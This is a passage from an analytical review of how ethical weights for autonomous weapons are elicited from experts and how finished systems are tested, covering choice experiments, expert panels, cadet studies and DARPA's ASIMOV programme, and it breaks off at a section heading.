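The weights imply that necessity is worth about two-thirds as much as avoiding harm to civilians. Whether the data support this depends on how the researchers coded the extent of each violation, which the article does not state. Its results strongly suggest that the two violations in every scenario were coded as the same size, say 1 each. If so, the equal-weights model would always answer "neither", and 17.8% of expert answers would be "neither". Random answers should then match expert answers 0.4 × 82.2% + 0.2 × 17.8% = 36.4% of the time, which is the figure in the table.

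The coding was almost certainly 1 for a violated principle and 0 otherwise, or something equivalent. If so, the answer to each scenario depends only on which of two weights is larger. The experts' answers therefore support only an order of priority, because the weights 1.00, 0.65, 0.25 and 0.00 give the same six answers as 4, 3, 2 and 1, or as 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. The figure of 0.65 was not among the five values in the first search, so it must have come from the small random variations, which could improve the score only by chance.

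The sizes of the weights begin to matter when one plan violates two principles. Suppose plan A harms civilians, while plan B is unnecessary and disproportionate. With the published weights, B scores 0.65 + 0.25 = 0.90 against 1.00 for A, so B is the smaller violation. With weights of 1.00, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.00, which fit the survey equally well, B scores 1.30 and A becomes the smaller violation. A commander who used the model in such a case would get an answer that the experts' judgements did not determine.

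Reed and colleagues also conclude that harm to civilians did not overshadow everything else, unlike in the Metric of Evil. The weights don't establish this, because a rule that always put civilians first, and used the other principles only when no civilians were at stake, would give the same answers as the fitted model in all six scenarios. Their civilian-only version scored badly because it had to answer "neither" in the three scenarios where the civilian principle was not at issue.

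The experts' disagreement is better evidence for their conclusion. The civilian-only version's score implies that, in the three scenarios where civilians were at risk, at most 62% of expert answers favoured the option that spared them. The rest favoured the other option or neither.

The researchers acknowledge several other limits. The weights stay the same in every situation, although self-defence, for example, may matter more in some cases than in others. One respondent reported often being able to think of much better options than the two offered. Somebody could also adjust the weights to justify a plan already chosen.

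### Choice experiments

A choice experiment can recover the sizes of the weights as well as their order. Economists and transport researchers use it to find out what people will trade for what. The researcher describes each option by several attributes, such as expected casualties and the share of drones stopped, and varies the level of each attribute from question to question. The usual statistical model, called a logit, gives each option a weighted score U and assumes that people choose the higher score more often as the gap widens:

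probability of choosing A = e^U(A) ÷ (e^U(A) + e^U(B))

The gap is zero if people split evenly, 1 if 73% choose A, and 2 if 88% choose A. The Alabama survey also recorded how many people chose each option, but its fitting used these counts only to determine which weight was larger.

In the earlier air-defence example, option A stopped 90% of the drones with 0.3 expected civilian casualties, and option B stopped 60% with 0.05. Suppose officers answer many questions of this kind, and the best-fitting model scores each option as U = 5 × share stopped − 5 × expected casualties. (The numbers are invented.) The two weights are equal, so w, the weight on casualties in the earlier formula, is 1.0. Option A scores 3.0 and option B scores 2.75, and the model predicts that 56% of officers would choose A. A machine that picks the higher score will choose A every time. Unless someone reports the predicted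 split along with the weights, the legislators who approve the weights may not learn that about 44% of officers would be expected to choose B.

The logit also treats disagreement as random variation around one shared set of weights. If half the officers put civilians first and the other half put the base first, the fitted weights are an average that may not describe any of them. More complex models can allow for such differences, but they need more participants.

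Elands and colleagues announced choice experiments in 2019. One on cars eventually appeared in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025), which recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, 78% of them students. Leon Kester of TNO co-wrote both this study and the 2019 article. A military version does not seem to have been published. *Value Sensitive Design meets Participatory Value Evaluation for autonomous systems in Defence* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Spruit and colleagues, 2023) applied a related method in Australia.

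The car study still comes closest to demonstrating TNO's plan. Each participant answered 24 questions about an automated car in an unavoidable dilemma, choosing between two actions or no action. Six attributes described each outcome: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, how much of a full life the victim had already lived, whether the car broke the law, and environmental harm.

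The researchers fitted the weights on four-fifths of the data and predicted the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every part. The average accuracy was 63.8%. Participants rarely chose "no action", so guessing between the two actions would have been right nearly half the time. The weights therefore predict choices modestly better than guessing. This is a better test than the REV model received.

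In a pilot study for the experiment, physical harm dominated every other attribute, the same problem that had spoiled the Metric of Evil. The researchers therefore never offered a choice between an outcome with severe injury or death and one with minor injury or none. Their finished function always ranks the less harmful of these two categories higher, and uses the weights only when both outcomes fall into the same category. This makes the other weights easier to estimate, but the most important trade-off is now an assumption. Researchers developing a military version would need to ask experts about it directly, because commanders often have to decide whether a large advantage is worth a small risk of killing someone.

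Some of the fitted weights would surprise the participants whose answers produced them. In the life-and-death scenarios, a death scored 1.15 points worse than a severe injury, while a traffic violation by the car lowered the score by between 1.24 and 1.87 points. With everything else equal, the function would rank a lawful manoeuvre that killed someone above an unlawful one that severely injured them. The estimates are uncertain, and it seems unlikely that many participants would defend this as a rule. Gros and colleagues recommend checking the function against real behaviour or realistic simulations. Showing participants what their answers imply and asking whether they accept it would be at least as useful.

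An earlier study by the same group examined the choice of attributes, which the Alabama researchers had taken from books. In *A methodology for ethical decision‑making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to rate how relevant each attribute was in various traffic scenarios and to add any that were missing. Participants suggested adding environmental harm, and the later choice experiment included it. Participants also rated four attributes, including physical harm and legality, differently in life-and-death situations than in ordinary driving. This supports the worry that a single fixed set of weights is too simple.

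In the theory behind the study, a legislature or similar body appoints the people who give these ratings, but the researchers recruited them through posters and word of mouth and paid them ten euros each. That is reasonable for testing a method, but the resulting weights should not be used in a car, let alone a weapon.

### A model for AI fighter pilots

A recent South Korean project, funded by the country's defence ministry, developed a model with weights that were not elicited from experts. *A Combat Scenario-Based Model for Quantifying Ethical Decision‑Making in Military AI* (2025), a conference paper reprinted by *In Compliance*, describes a function for judging the decisions of an AI fighter pilot. One part scores compliance with national ethical principles from the United States, the European Union, South Korea and China, and the other scores compliance with the law of armed conflict.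 The model adjusts both parts for the tactical situation, including how urgent the decision is, and combines them using a factor called δ.

The weights came from a simulation, so in effect nobody set them, although the researchers chose the ranges and the form of the function. They generated 100 combinations of values for each part, added 1,000 random sets of battlefield conditions, and calculated scores for 38 scenarios. They report no survey of pilots or military lawyers and no comparison with human judgements.

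A simulation like this can show how much the score changes when the weights change, which is useful to know before debating exact values, but it can't show that the score is right. The paper reports that the results varied least when δ was near 0.5, and describes this as the best balance between national ethics and the law. But the equal average of two varying numbers usually varies less than one of them alone, as with the average of two dice, even if one of the numbers has nothing to do with ethics.

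Combining the two parts in this way also makes legal compliance a weighted goal rather than a constraint, so a high score for national principles can offset a low score for legal compliance.

The paper nevertheless uses stability to decide where people are needed. It puts six scenarios in a stable group, describes them as suitable for autonomous decisions, and says human involvement can be minimised. One of the six is a limited air strike in an area where civilians live. Another is escorting a civilian aircraft under threat, which the paper elsewhere lists among the least stable scenarios for the legal part of the function. The table of groups omits four of the 38 scenarios, including the decision whether to recognise an enemy's gesture of surrender.

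## Do the experts agree, and whom do they speak for?

In the Alabama survey, pairs of experts gave matching answers barely more often than chance. But the researchers had chosen hard dilemmas, and each respondent answered alone, so experts might still agree on easier cases or after talking to one another. Several later studies offer evidence on this, but most are small, and their questions and participants differ.

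### A drone, a rock and two panels

Verdiesen and Dignum (2022), in *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment*, invited 33 people who worked on autonomous weapons or related subjects to discuss one scenario. Fourteen took part, in two online panels, and twelve gave usable answers. About a third were researchers, a quarter worked at the Dutch Ministry of Defence, and the others came from policymaking, industry and an NGO. Only about a fifth were military personnel.

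In the scenario, an armed drone protects soldiers who are clearing a road of improvised bombs. It detects movement behind a large rock 300 metres from the soldiers and identifies weapons aimed at them. Before the session, each participant wrote down an advantage and a disadvantage of every option and ranked the options. During the session, they picked the values at stake from a list of sixteen, discussed them and ranked the options again. The researchers combined the rankings with a Borda count, which adds up each option's ranks and puts the lowest total first.

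| What the drone does | Place before discussion | Place after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warns the soldiers and does nothing more | 1 | 1 |
| Asks permission to fire | 2 | 2 |
| Recognises the faces of enemy members with 99% confidence, then asks permission to fire | 3 | 3 |
| Fires automatically | 4 | 5 |
| Recognises the faces with 99% confidence, then fires automatically | 5 | 4 |
| "None of the options is acceptable" | 6 | 6 |

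The three options that left the decision to people took the top three places both before and after the discussion. Only the two automatic options changed places. That swap is weak evidence that the discussion made a difference, because no comparison group ranked the options twice without one. Most participants said they had not changed their order, or had not meant to. If one person swaps two neighbouring options, the gap between the options' totals changes by two points, so one or two people could have reversed a close result.

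The ranking also can't show which options the experts would accept. An expert who accepts a warning has to reject the statement that no option is acceptable, even if she finds automatic fire appalling. If one of the twelve had ranked that statement first and the rest had ranked it last, it would still have come last overall. The scenario was also easy because it mentions no bystanders, so the panels never had to weigh civilian lives against the soldiers'.

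The discussion was more informative than the ranking. An expert in computer vision thought 99% confidence was too uncertain and made the system harder to understand, but the soldiers took the same figure as a sign of reliability. The soldiers judged the scenario by the rules of engagement and signs of hostile intent, while a policymaker wanted the commander to have information she could review. Another participant was very uncomfortable with the image recognition and raised privacy concerns about this "big brother" scenario.

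Some of these gaps can close. Software that reports 99% confidence may not be right 99% of the time, but an engineer can measure how often it is wrong and tell the soldiers. But no test will settle how much privacy an army should respect. Similarly, participants in Verdiesen and Dignum's panels gained insight into one another's views, but the two researchers do not expect such discussions to produce mutual understanding about whether to deploy these weapons at all.

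The panels also improved the list of values. The original list included proportionality, but participants pointed out that it lacked distinction, necessity and precaution, which are also principles of humanitarian law. This is a good reason to let experts add to a list before asking them to rank its items.

### Soldiers and voters

In *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons*, Verdiesen (2017) studied 239 people at the Dutch Ministry of Defence to test whether soldiers regard an autonomous weapon as just another tool. Each participant read one of three versions of a story, which had the same actions and outcome but a different weapon: a drone operated by a person, an autonomous weapon, or an autonomous weapon that could also plan and set its own goals.

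The respondents attributed more thought, free will and goal-setting to the autonomous weapon than to the human-operated drone, even when the story described no such abilities. They trusted the autonomous weapon less and felt more anxious about it. They thought the human-operated drone showed more respect for human dignity, although they considered both weapons' actions equally fair. The objection that killing by machine violates dignity therefore has some support inside a defence ministry.

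Verdiesen wanted to know how both the general public and the military see these weapons, but the experiment can't show where their views differ. All of its civilians worked for the ministry, and she reports their answers together with the soldiers'. She recommended a separate survey of Dutch civilians. The basic autonomous version also had 32 more respondents than the human-operated one, possibly because people who expected questions about autonomous weapons quit the survey when they got an ordinary drone.

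In *Autonomous military systems beyond human control*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,980 members of the Australian public from an online panel and weighted their answers by age, gender and education. Boshuijzen-van Burken wanted the public's views partly because the military recruits from society, according to her university, UNSW (2023).

The respondents improved two basic designs, an autonomous submarine that clears mines and an autonomous drone that drops bombs. Each improvement had a price, and the budget covered only about a quarter of what was on offer. This matters because people tend to call every value important when they don't have to choose between them. The researchers told respondents that the drone already hit its intended target in 98% of cases.

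For the drone, 40% of respondents bought video recordings of the bombings, 39% an emergency communication system, 32% extra batteries and 28% human-assisted decision-making. One respondent worried about accidentally bombing "a party boat or something". Respondents were sharply divided over human assistance. The researchers used a statistical method to group people who made similar choices, and found three groups. Nobody in the largest group (58% of respondents) bought human assistance, while almost everyone in the smallest (19%) did. The remaining 23% all bought the emergency communication system, and about four in ten of them also bought human assistance.

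Respondents' general opinions did not predict their choices well. When asked directly, 54% supported developing technology that can detect and strike a target, and 33% did not. Most of the 33% would accept it if it did the job better than people, but 8% of all respondents would still oppose it. Among those who chose no human assistance, 30% had said they did not support such technology.

The Dutch panels did not have to give anything up for human control, while each Australian who bought it had less to spend on batteries or cameras, so the results don't show that the public cares less about it than the panels did. Experts also shaped what the public could choose. In an earlier group session, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had collected the values of stakeholders, who were concerned about the environment and about economic and geopolitical stability. Engineers, lawyers, ethicists and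 NGO representatives then helped to design the survey. It offered a clasp that would let the bomber spread seeds, which 18% of respondents bought. It did not offer a cheaper form of human control, which more people might have bought.

### Twelve experts and 156 distinctions

Experts may also disagree because they use the same word for different things. In 2024, researchers from TNO and two Australian institutions studied whether people mean different things by "human control". They interviewed twelve experts from the Netherlands and Australia for about two hours each. Four worked on human factors (how people use technology), four on engineering and AI, three on philosophy, and one was from the military.

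The researchers used the repertory grid technique, which psychologists developed to study how individuals see the world. The interviewer presents three things and asks which two are alike and how they differ from the third. Given a cat, a dog and an elephant, someone might answer that the first two make suitable pets, which gives a scale from "suitable as a pet" to "not suitable". The interviewer repeats this with other sets of three until the person runs out of new distinctions. The person then rates each item on every scale from 1 to 5. This technique has an advantage over an ordinary questionnaire because the experts supply the scales themselves.

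The twelve experts compared eight systems, including a car, a remotely piloted Reaper drone, a munition that seeks out radars, a tiny drone that recognises a person's face and kills them, and a program that spreads propaganda. They named 156 distinctions between the systems. The researchers grouped 111 of these into 17 shared ones, such as how autonomous a system is, how destructive it is and when a person controls it. None of the 17 occurred to all twelve experts. The average overlap between two experts was about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about what two people would score if they each named ten distinctions and had three in common.

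The figure of 0.18 may not mean that the experts lack a common language, though the researchers blame the slow progress of the debate on the lack of one. The technique asks people for differences, and twelve specialists are unlikely to all think of the same ones. The researchers know of no comparable figure from another field, so nobody can say whether 0.18 is low. They also had to decide by hand which distinctions meant the same thing. Their sample included one military expert and apparently no lawyer.

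The experts also rated how morally wrong each system was. On average they rated the propaganda program worst, followed by the face-recognising drone, but their ratings varied widely. Some of this variation came from missing information, as several experts said they needed to know how a system had been tested and where its users would deploy it. Other differences would probably remain even if the experts defined their terms the same way. Some saw no fundamental difference between a munition that hunts radars and one that hunts people, but someone could share their definition of "control" and still think that difference decisive.

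### Do the machines change their judges?

If experts see a machine's advice while they are judging it, the advice may influence them. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple form of this with vision AI, software that detects objects on a screen and labels them. Cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy watched twelve short clips in which a person carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone approached a member of the cadets' own side, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had a correct label, some a wrong one and some none. Under the rules of engagement, the right answer was to shoot only the people with weapons.

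Fifty-four cadets saw clear clips, and the labels had no significant effect on how often the cadets were right. The researchers then blurred the clips for another 27 cadets and again found no significant effect. Many participants said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake.

The study does not prove that labels are harmless. For a rifle carrier in the blurred clips, the statistical model estimated that cadets made the right decision 87% of the time with an incorrect label and, oddly, only 70% of the time with no label. The sample was too small to distinguish even this large difference from chance. The cadets also had about twenty seconds per clip, which gave them time to look for themselves.

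The cadets' mistakes are more revealing than the labels. The model for the clear clips estimates that they decided correctly about 94% of the time when a person in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32% when the person held a camera, so about two-thirds of the camera decisions were to shoot. The camera's unusual shape may explain this. The paper concludes that the cadets hesitated to shoot, because they were right 96% of the time when they should have held fire but only 69% when they should have fired. Those percentages fit the other results much better if they mean that 96% of the decisions to hold fire were right, and 69% of the decisions to shoot, which would make the cadets too quick to fire. The cadets were also highly confident, even when they were wrong.

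A machine trained on the cadets' decisions would have learned to shoot people with cameras, which is a good reason to ask military experts which rule they endorse instead of copying what they do. Misconduct is another reason. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recall a British marine who shot a wounded prisoner in 2011 and then told his comrades that he had just broken the Geneva Convention.

*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) tested advice about what to do in a wartime dilemma. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked with an assistant in a command simulation. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. Each cadet then faced a dilemma with five options. In one, all the soldiers died and all the civilians lived. Another was the reverse, and the remaining three were compromises. The option with the fewest total deaths killed the most civilians.

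The cadets first chose without advice. The assistant then recommended minimising total deaths, and 30 of the 62 changed their answers. When it gave the opposite recommendation, to minimise civilian deaths, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 of the 30 returned to their original answer. The robot was about as persuasive as the person, persuading 20 of 41 cadets compared with 10 of 21, although groups this small could miss a modest difference. One cadet wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and another could not remember who the human assistant was.

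Every cadet received the advice in the same order, and no control group answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers because they had second thoughts or guessed what the experimenters wanted. Both advisers also gave the same written advice, so the cadets may have responded to the argument and not to whoever made it. Even so, after reading a short recommendation, nearly half changed their position on how many civilians should die. A panel that first sees the plan a machine recommends may be similarly influenced to approve the objectives behind it. Organisers can reduce this risk by recording the experts' own answers beforehand and then presenting the competing arguments together.

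### What can be done with disagreement?

The simplest way to handle disagreement among experts is to average their answers. A machine needs one value for each weight, and an average gives every expert some influence. When people estimate a fact, such as the size of a crowd, averaging also tends to cancel their separate errors. This last benefit mostly disappears for moral weights, because two officers who value a bystander's life differently aren't necessarily making errors around a true value.

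Averages of rankings can also depend on which other options are on the list, so whoever writes the list can influence the result. Suppose seven of twelve experts prefer automatic fire with facial recognition to automatic fire without it, and five prefer the reverse. In a Borda count where first place counts as one point, second as two, and the lowest total wins, facial recognition wins by 17 points to 19. Suppose the list then gains a third option that all twelve consider worse than firing without facial recognition. The seven put it last, and the five put it second, ahead of facial recognition. The totals become 22 with facial recognition and 19 without, so firing without it wins, although nobody has changed their mind about the original two options.

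Reporting the spread avoids some of this. The Australian researchers did this by describing three groups of voters instead of one average voter. A spread can also show that a disagreement makes no practical difference. In the earlier air-defence example, the system's choice changed when the weight on civilian casualties reached 1.2. If the experts' weights run from 1.5 to 6, they disagree by a factor of four but would all choose the safer option for the town. If the weights run from 0.5 to 3, the choice is contested and someone with authority has to make it. But the machine still needs an instruction, and an official given a wide range can pick whichever end suits him.

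Law can settle some disputes, because states have already agreed on rules that protect people whom a majority might ignore. If the cadets' dilemma had involved deliberately attacking civilians to reduce the total number of deaths, the rule of distinction would have forbidden it, however many cadets were in favour. But the law permits a wide range of choices, so experts who accept the same treaty can still want very different weights.

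The remaining option is to leave contested cases to a human commander, who can see circumstances that no panel foresaw and can answer for her decision. The Dutch panels also preferred options of this kind. But the guard at the gate has only seconds, and people often defer to machines. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe this tendency to trust computerised systems too much, even against one's own judgement, as "automation bias". Leaving the case to a commander also doesn't resolve the disagreement among experts. It replaces their views with the commander's, so the danger to the same village might depend on who is on duty.

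These methods work better in combination. The law should first rule out impermissible options. Reporting the spread of expert opinion then shows which remaining cases are contested. A commander can decide the contested cases that allow time for thought, provided she has the information she needs. For cases that move too fast for that, a government or parliament has to choose in advance and say that it did so against the advice of some experts. Averaging expert opinions is most defensible when the differences are small and hardly affect what the machine does.

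### The people under the drone

None of these studies was designed to include civilians who live where the weapons would operate. Verdiesen's method, value-sensitive design, distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a technology, from indirect stakeholders, whose lives it affects. Villagers living under an armed drone clearly belong to the second group. Verdiesen says she chose the military and the general public because they were available. Australian voters have a claim to be heard because the armed forces act in their name, but few of them expect to live where the drone they designed would operate.

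Villagers also know things the experts may not. In the Dutch scenario, someone from the area might say that shepherds rest behind that rock at midday and carry rifles to protect against thieves. A general or a software engineer is unlikely to think of this reason to doubt the drone's identification. Villagers might also disagree with the experts about values. A commander may regard a damaged well as minor property damage, while the people who drink from it may consider the damage worse than several wounded men.

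Consulting the people who live where these systems will be used is difficult, because an army rarely knows years ahead where it will fight and won't show its targeting rules to people in enemy territory. Villagers who talk to foreign soldiers may face reprisals, and some will support one side in the war. Designers could instead consult refugees, survivors of earlier wars, and aid workers who have lived among them. These people can't speak for every future village, but consulting them would be better than consulting no one. A single NGO member on a panel of twelve can't represent these villagers on her own, especially if her organisation works on arms control rather than in the places where the fighting happens.

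The absence of these people also limits what a consensus of experts can prove. Agreement is good evidence when people have reached the same answer independently and have a record of being right. Officers often attend the same academies and study the same manuals, so twelve matching answers may reflect one lesson they all learned. Their record also can't be checked the way a weather forecaster's can, because no later event reveals the correct weight for a bystander's life. Patriot's developers, trainers and users largely agreed that its crews would catch the software's errors, and their agreement made it less likely that anyone would test that assumption.

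Agreement would be stronger evidence that a judgment is right if it came from people with different interests and reasons. If an artillery officer, a military lawyer, an aid worker and a refugee all reject the same plan, a shared professional habit probably doesn't explain it. They could still be wrong, as whole societies have been about who deserves protection in war.

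## How is a finished system tested against the agreed objectives?

Engineers can do much of the work of checking whether a finished system meets the objectives a panel has agreed on, because most of it is verification. But they need a measurable stand-in for each thing the panel cares about. Turning "take care around bystanders" into a rule such as "never mark a target within 50 metres of a detected civilian" requires someone to choose the distance.

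### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage military research, has hired seven teams to develop such tests for autonomous weapons. The tests described in DARPA's call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), would measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready a given weapon is to act in it. The teams do not build weapons or write their software. DARPA wanted them to express the results as autonomy readiness levels, like the technology readiness levels that engineers have used since the 1970s. The levels had to reflect the Pentagon's five principles for AI, under which a system should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

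DARPA planned two phases of twelve months each. In the first, the teams break the principles down into things they can test and build a simulator that generates scenarios. The second adds harder scenarios, including enemy deception and sudden changes in the rules of engagement, and the government may compare the simulator with data from real sensors. DARPA also set targets for the tests themselves:

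| Measure | What it shows | Phase 1 target | Phase 2 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of scenarios that the test can score correctly | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | How often the test returns the correct level when a scenario changes slightly | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | How few inputs the test needs to keep most of its coverage | None | Not yet set |

Coverage and repeatability depend on somebody knowing the correct level. Otherwise, a test that gave every weapon the same level would look perfectly repeatable. Small changes can also matter morally. A simulator might treat a family inside a parked taxi as a minor variation, even though their presence makes it a different case from an empty taxi.

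Outside experts contribute to the programme in several ways. A government team, including military testers and the armed services, suggests scenarios and independently evaluates the contractors' work. The future users decide how many conditions the tests must cover, and DARPA expected more than a hundred. A separate group on ethical, legal and societal implications comments on the scenarios, how the teams break down the values, and the behaviour of the systems they test. DARPA promises to review this group's input, but the call for proposals gives it no power to reject a test.

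In December 2024, DARPA (2024) named the seven contract holders: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales (UNSW). Some teams include experts from outside engineering. According to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*, a professor in UNSW's humanities school leads its project, with colleagues from law, engineering and psychology. 24/7 Space News reported that CoVar's team includes experts in ethics and in running combat operations. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

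Little has been published since. DARPA said in 2024 that the work would be public and that it intended to open the tools to everyone, although in its call for proposals it had expected contractors to need permission before publishing. The programme's page, DARPA's *ASIMOV*, describes the aims but lists no results. The most informative sources on the work are three papers whose authors include staff of Lockheed Martin, Kitware and UNSW. Only the Lockheed Martin paper cites the programme, and none of the three reports a figure for coverage or repeatability.

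### From "acts ethically" to a line in a log

*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, sets out the Lockheed Martin team's method. Ronald Arkin also designed the ethical governor, and two of his three co-authors work for Lockheed Martin. The method starts with the claim that a weapon acts ethically. Nobody can prove that directly, so the team replaces it with five claims, one for each Pentagon principle. They break each of these into smaller claims until they reach ones that a measurement can support. Engineers call the result an assurance case, which consists of claims, evidence, and an argument that connects them.

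The team's published diagram is still under development, so this chain for an armed drone is invented:

1. The drone acts ethically.
2. It acts responsibly.
3. It takes due care around protected buildings.
4. It recognises a hospital before it chooses a weapon.
5. In the simulation log, the entry "hospital detected" comes before the entry "weapon selected".

An engineer can check the last line in seconds. The step from the fourth line to the third is much weaker, because a drone could recognise the hospital and still choose a needlessly large bomb. The chain is missing a claim about bomb size, which a military lawyer reading it might notice at once but more simulated flights won't reveal.

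The readiness level depends on three scores. Two of them, the ethical difficulty of the use case and the ethical capability of the weapon, are fixed before any simulation starts. The team derives the capability score from documents such as the weapon's design and earlier test records. The third score, ethical activity, measures what the weapon does in each simulated run. Arkin and colleagues do not specify how they combine the three.

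Each of the five principles is scored with a number and sometimes a letter. Zero means that the proposed use is illegal. One means minimal legal compliance, as defined by a lawyer from the US military's Judge Advocate General's (JAG) Corps, and higher numbers show percentage improvements over that baseline. The letters mark ethical abilities beyond what the law requires. A stands for "double intention", the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle that soldiers should actively try to reduce civilian harm and make some sacrifice to do so. B stands for honour and D for help with difficult choices. C is puzzling because it stands for *jus ad bellum*, the question of whether a war is just to begin with, which no drone can assure. The paper's list of concerns includes *jus post bellum*, the aftermath of war, so C may be a slip.

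Keeping the letters separate from the number is a good feature because it means honour can't offset a weapon's illegality. The South Korean model for AI fighter pilots, by contrast, let other principles offset the law.

The higher numbers are harder to interpret. Suppose the lawyer's baseline is 90% of vehicles identified correctly, and a new drone manages 99%. Its accuracy is 10% better, but it makes 90% fewer errors. Either figure could go into the readiness level, and an engineer would probably make the choice. Some legal rules have no obvious percentage. An attack is either excessive or it isn't, and nobody has said what it would mean for one to be 20% more proportionate than the law requires.

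### The convoy, the hospital and the taxi

Arkin and colleagues illustrate the method with a convoy scenario from Arkin's earlier work on the governor. A drone flies a set route with permission to attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside marked zones. In the second zone it finds an enemy convoy. There is a hospital a short distance to the west, an apartment building that may be full of people to the north, and a stopped taxi to the south. The drone's controller then tries to attack.

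To test a drone on this case, the team would first score how hard the situation is and what the drone's documents show it can do. The simulator would then generate many versions of the scene. The paper doesn't list the variations, but they might include haze, a hospital with no visible markings or a taxi that starts to move. In each run, the software would record evidence of what the drone sensed, how it interpreted its surroundings and how it reasoned about the attack.

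The taxi scenario shows how the letters could distinguish between systems at the same level. The old governor allowed the attack despite the danger to anyone in the taxi. If a military lawyer considered that danger acceptable, a drone that did the same would reach level 1. A drone that waited for the taxi to leave, at the risk of losing the convoy, might earn level 1 with an A. But the paper reports no scores for this scenario, so nobody outside the project can tell whether the method distinguishes the two drones in practice.

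The decisions behind such a score fall to different people:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Permitted targets and zones | Commanders, under rules of engagement that military lawyers help to write |
| Minimal legal compliance | A military lawyer |
| The smaller claims that make up "acts ethically" | The research team |
| The difficulty of the scene | The research team |
| The variations the simulator generates | The research team |
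| The sensor readings and log entries that count as evidence | The research team |

The programme's ethics advisers can comment on the last four, though a good team would ask a lawyer about them too. The paper reserves only the baseline for a lawyer. The scenario also comes from the designer of the governor, which is a little uncomfortable because a drone with a similar governor would face a case that its design already accounts for.

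### A score that rises after a failure

The Kitware team has published far more detail. In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) broke the five principles down into 43 attributes, 121 behaviours and 135 individual checks. Kitware (2024) announced a $3.9 million ASIMOV contract, and most of the organisations on its team also appear on the paper.

Each check has a difficulty from 0 to 100, taken from a table of conditions. In the table for detecting vehicles, light rain counts as 20 and the thickest fog as 100. A run's difficulty is the lowest value among its conditions, so that a success never earns too much credit. If the drone passes the check, its score is that difficulty. If it fails, it earns no score, and a second number called "confidence" falls. A group of checks gets the lowest score among those the drone passed.

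Diller and colleagues give this example:

| | Check 1 (difficulty 30) | Check 2 (difficulty 80) | Check 3 (difficulty 50) | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 30 | 100% |
| Run 2 | Fail | Pass | Pass | 50 | 67% |
| Average | | | | 40 | 83% |

Failing the easiest check raised the drone's score from 30 to 50. A drone that passed everything in both runs would finish with 30, while this one performed worse and finishes with 40. Diller and colleagues point out this effect and rely on the reader to look at both numbers, but a hurried commander comparing two drones may look only at the first number.

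Their formula can also hide a failure, because it counts the share of groups one level down that have any score. In run 2, the first check's group still has a score because the drone passed the second check. Read literally, the formula therefore gives 100% confidence, and software that follows it would not show the failure one level up. The example gets 67% because it counts individual checks instead.

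Diller and colleagues tested a simulated drone that searched for equipment such as a mobile radar. They used 215 configurations that varied the drone's approach, how well the targets were hidden, and how many civilians were nearby and how close they were. The drone classified objects well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in runs with a low difficulty rating, which a test of mission success alone would not have revealed. They concluded that nobody should deploy the drone where civilians are likely to be present.

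However, the low ratings don't prove that those runs were easy. Under the lowest-value rule, a vehicle search in the thickest fog at noon gets a difficulty of 10 because the light is good. The table also shows how easily "ethical" difficulty can become ordinary technical difficulty. Rain, fog and altitude make a vehicle harder to see, but they don't change the moral question of what to do about it. The team can use the simulator to help separate the two by replacing the drone's camera software with perfect information. Poor vision can't be the cause if the drone still marks targets beside civilians.

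Officers could contribute a good deal to testing, even if they can't program, because the software turns scenarios written in ordinary English into simulations. A major could describe a street that worries her, for example. Users can also change the difficulty tables, which lets them correct a bad table but also raise a score without improving the drone. The planners who made the 2006 Patriot test easier had to rewrite test events, whereas users of this software would only need to edit a table.

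### Weights without people

An officer can't decide how much civilian harm matters in each of the thousands of scenarios a simulator runs. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, therefore propose that people approve the ethical measures before the simulation and choose among the results afterwards. During the simulation, software weights each measure by how much it varies. They reason that a measure that hardly changes does little to distinguish one option from another. In their example, casualties should get less weight if they are high in every scenario.

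That makes sense for finding differences between options, but it is a strange way to decide what matters. In the three researchers' invented example, an autonomous weapon faces two types of situation. The first averages 15 for protecting friendly forces and 4 for proportionality, and the second averages 8 and 10. The software has to determine which type suits the weapon better.

| Method | Weight on protecting forces | Weight on proportionality | Score, first type | Score, second type |
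|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation within each measure | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Comparison between measures | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 |
| Comparison with an expert's forecast | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |

The recommendation reverses when the expert's forecast is included, which Akay and colleagues take as a sign that human judgement matters. But the expert does not say how important proportionality is. She estimates how its variation will divide between the two types of situation, and the method gives the most weight to the measure on which her estimate was furthest from the simulation. If she had estimated the proportionality figures exactly, proportionality would have received a weight of zero. Akay and colleagues assume that the commander has already built the importance of each measure into its scale. If so, the commander makes the moral choice when setting the scales, and the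 automatic weights may undo it.

### Checking the orders before launch

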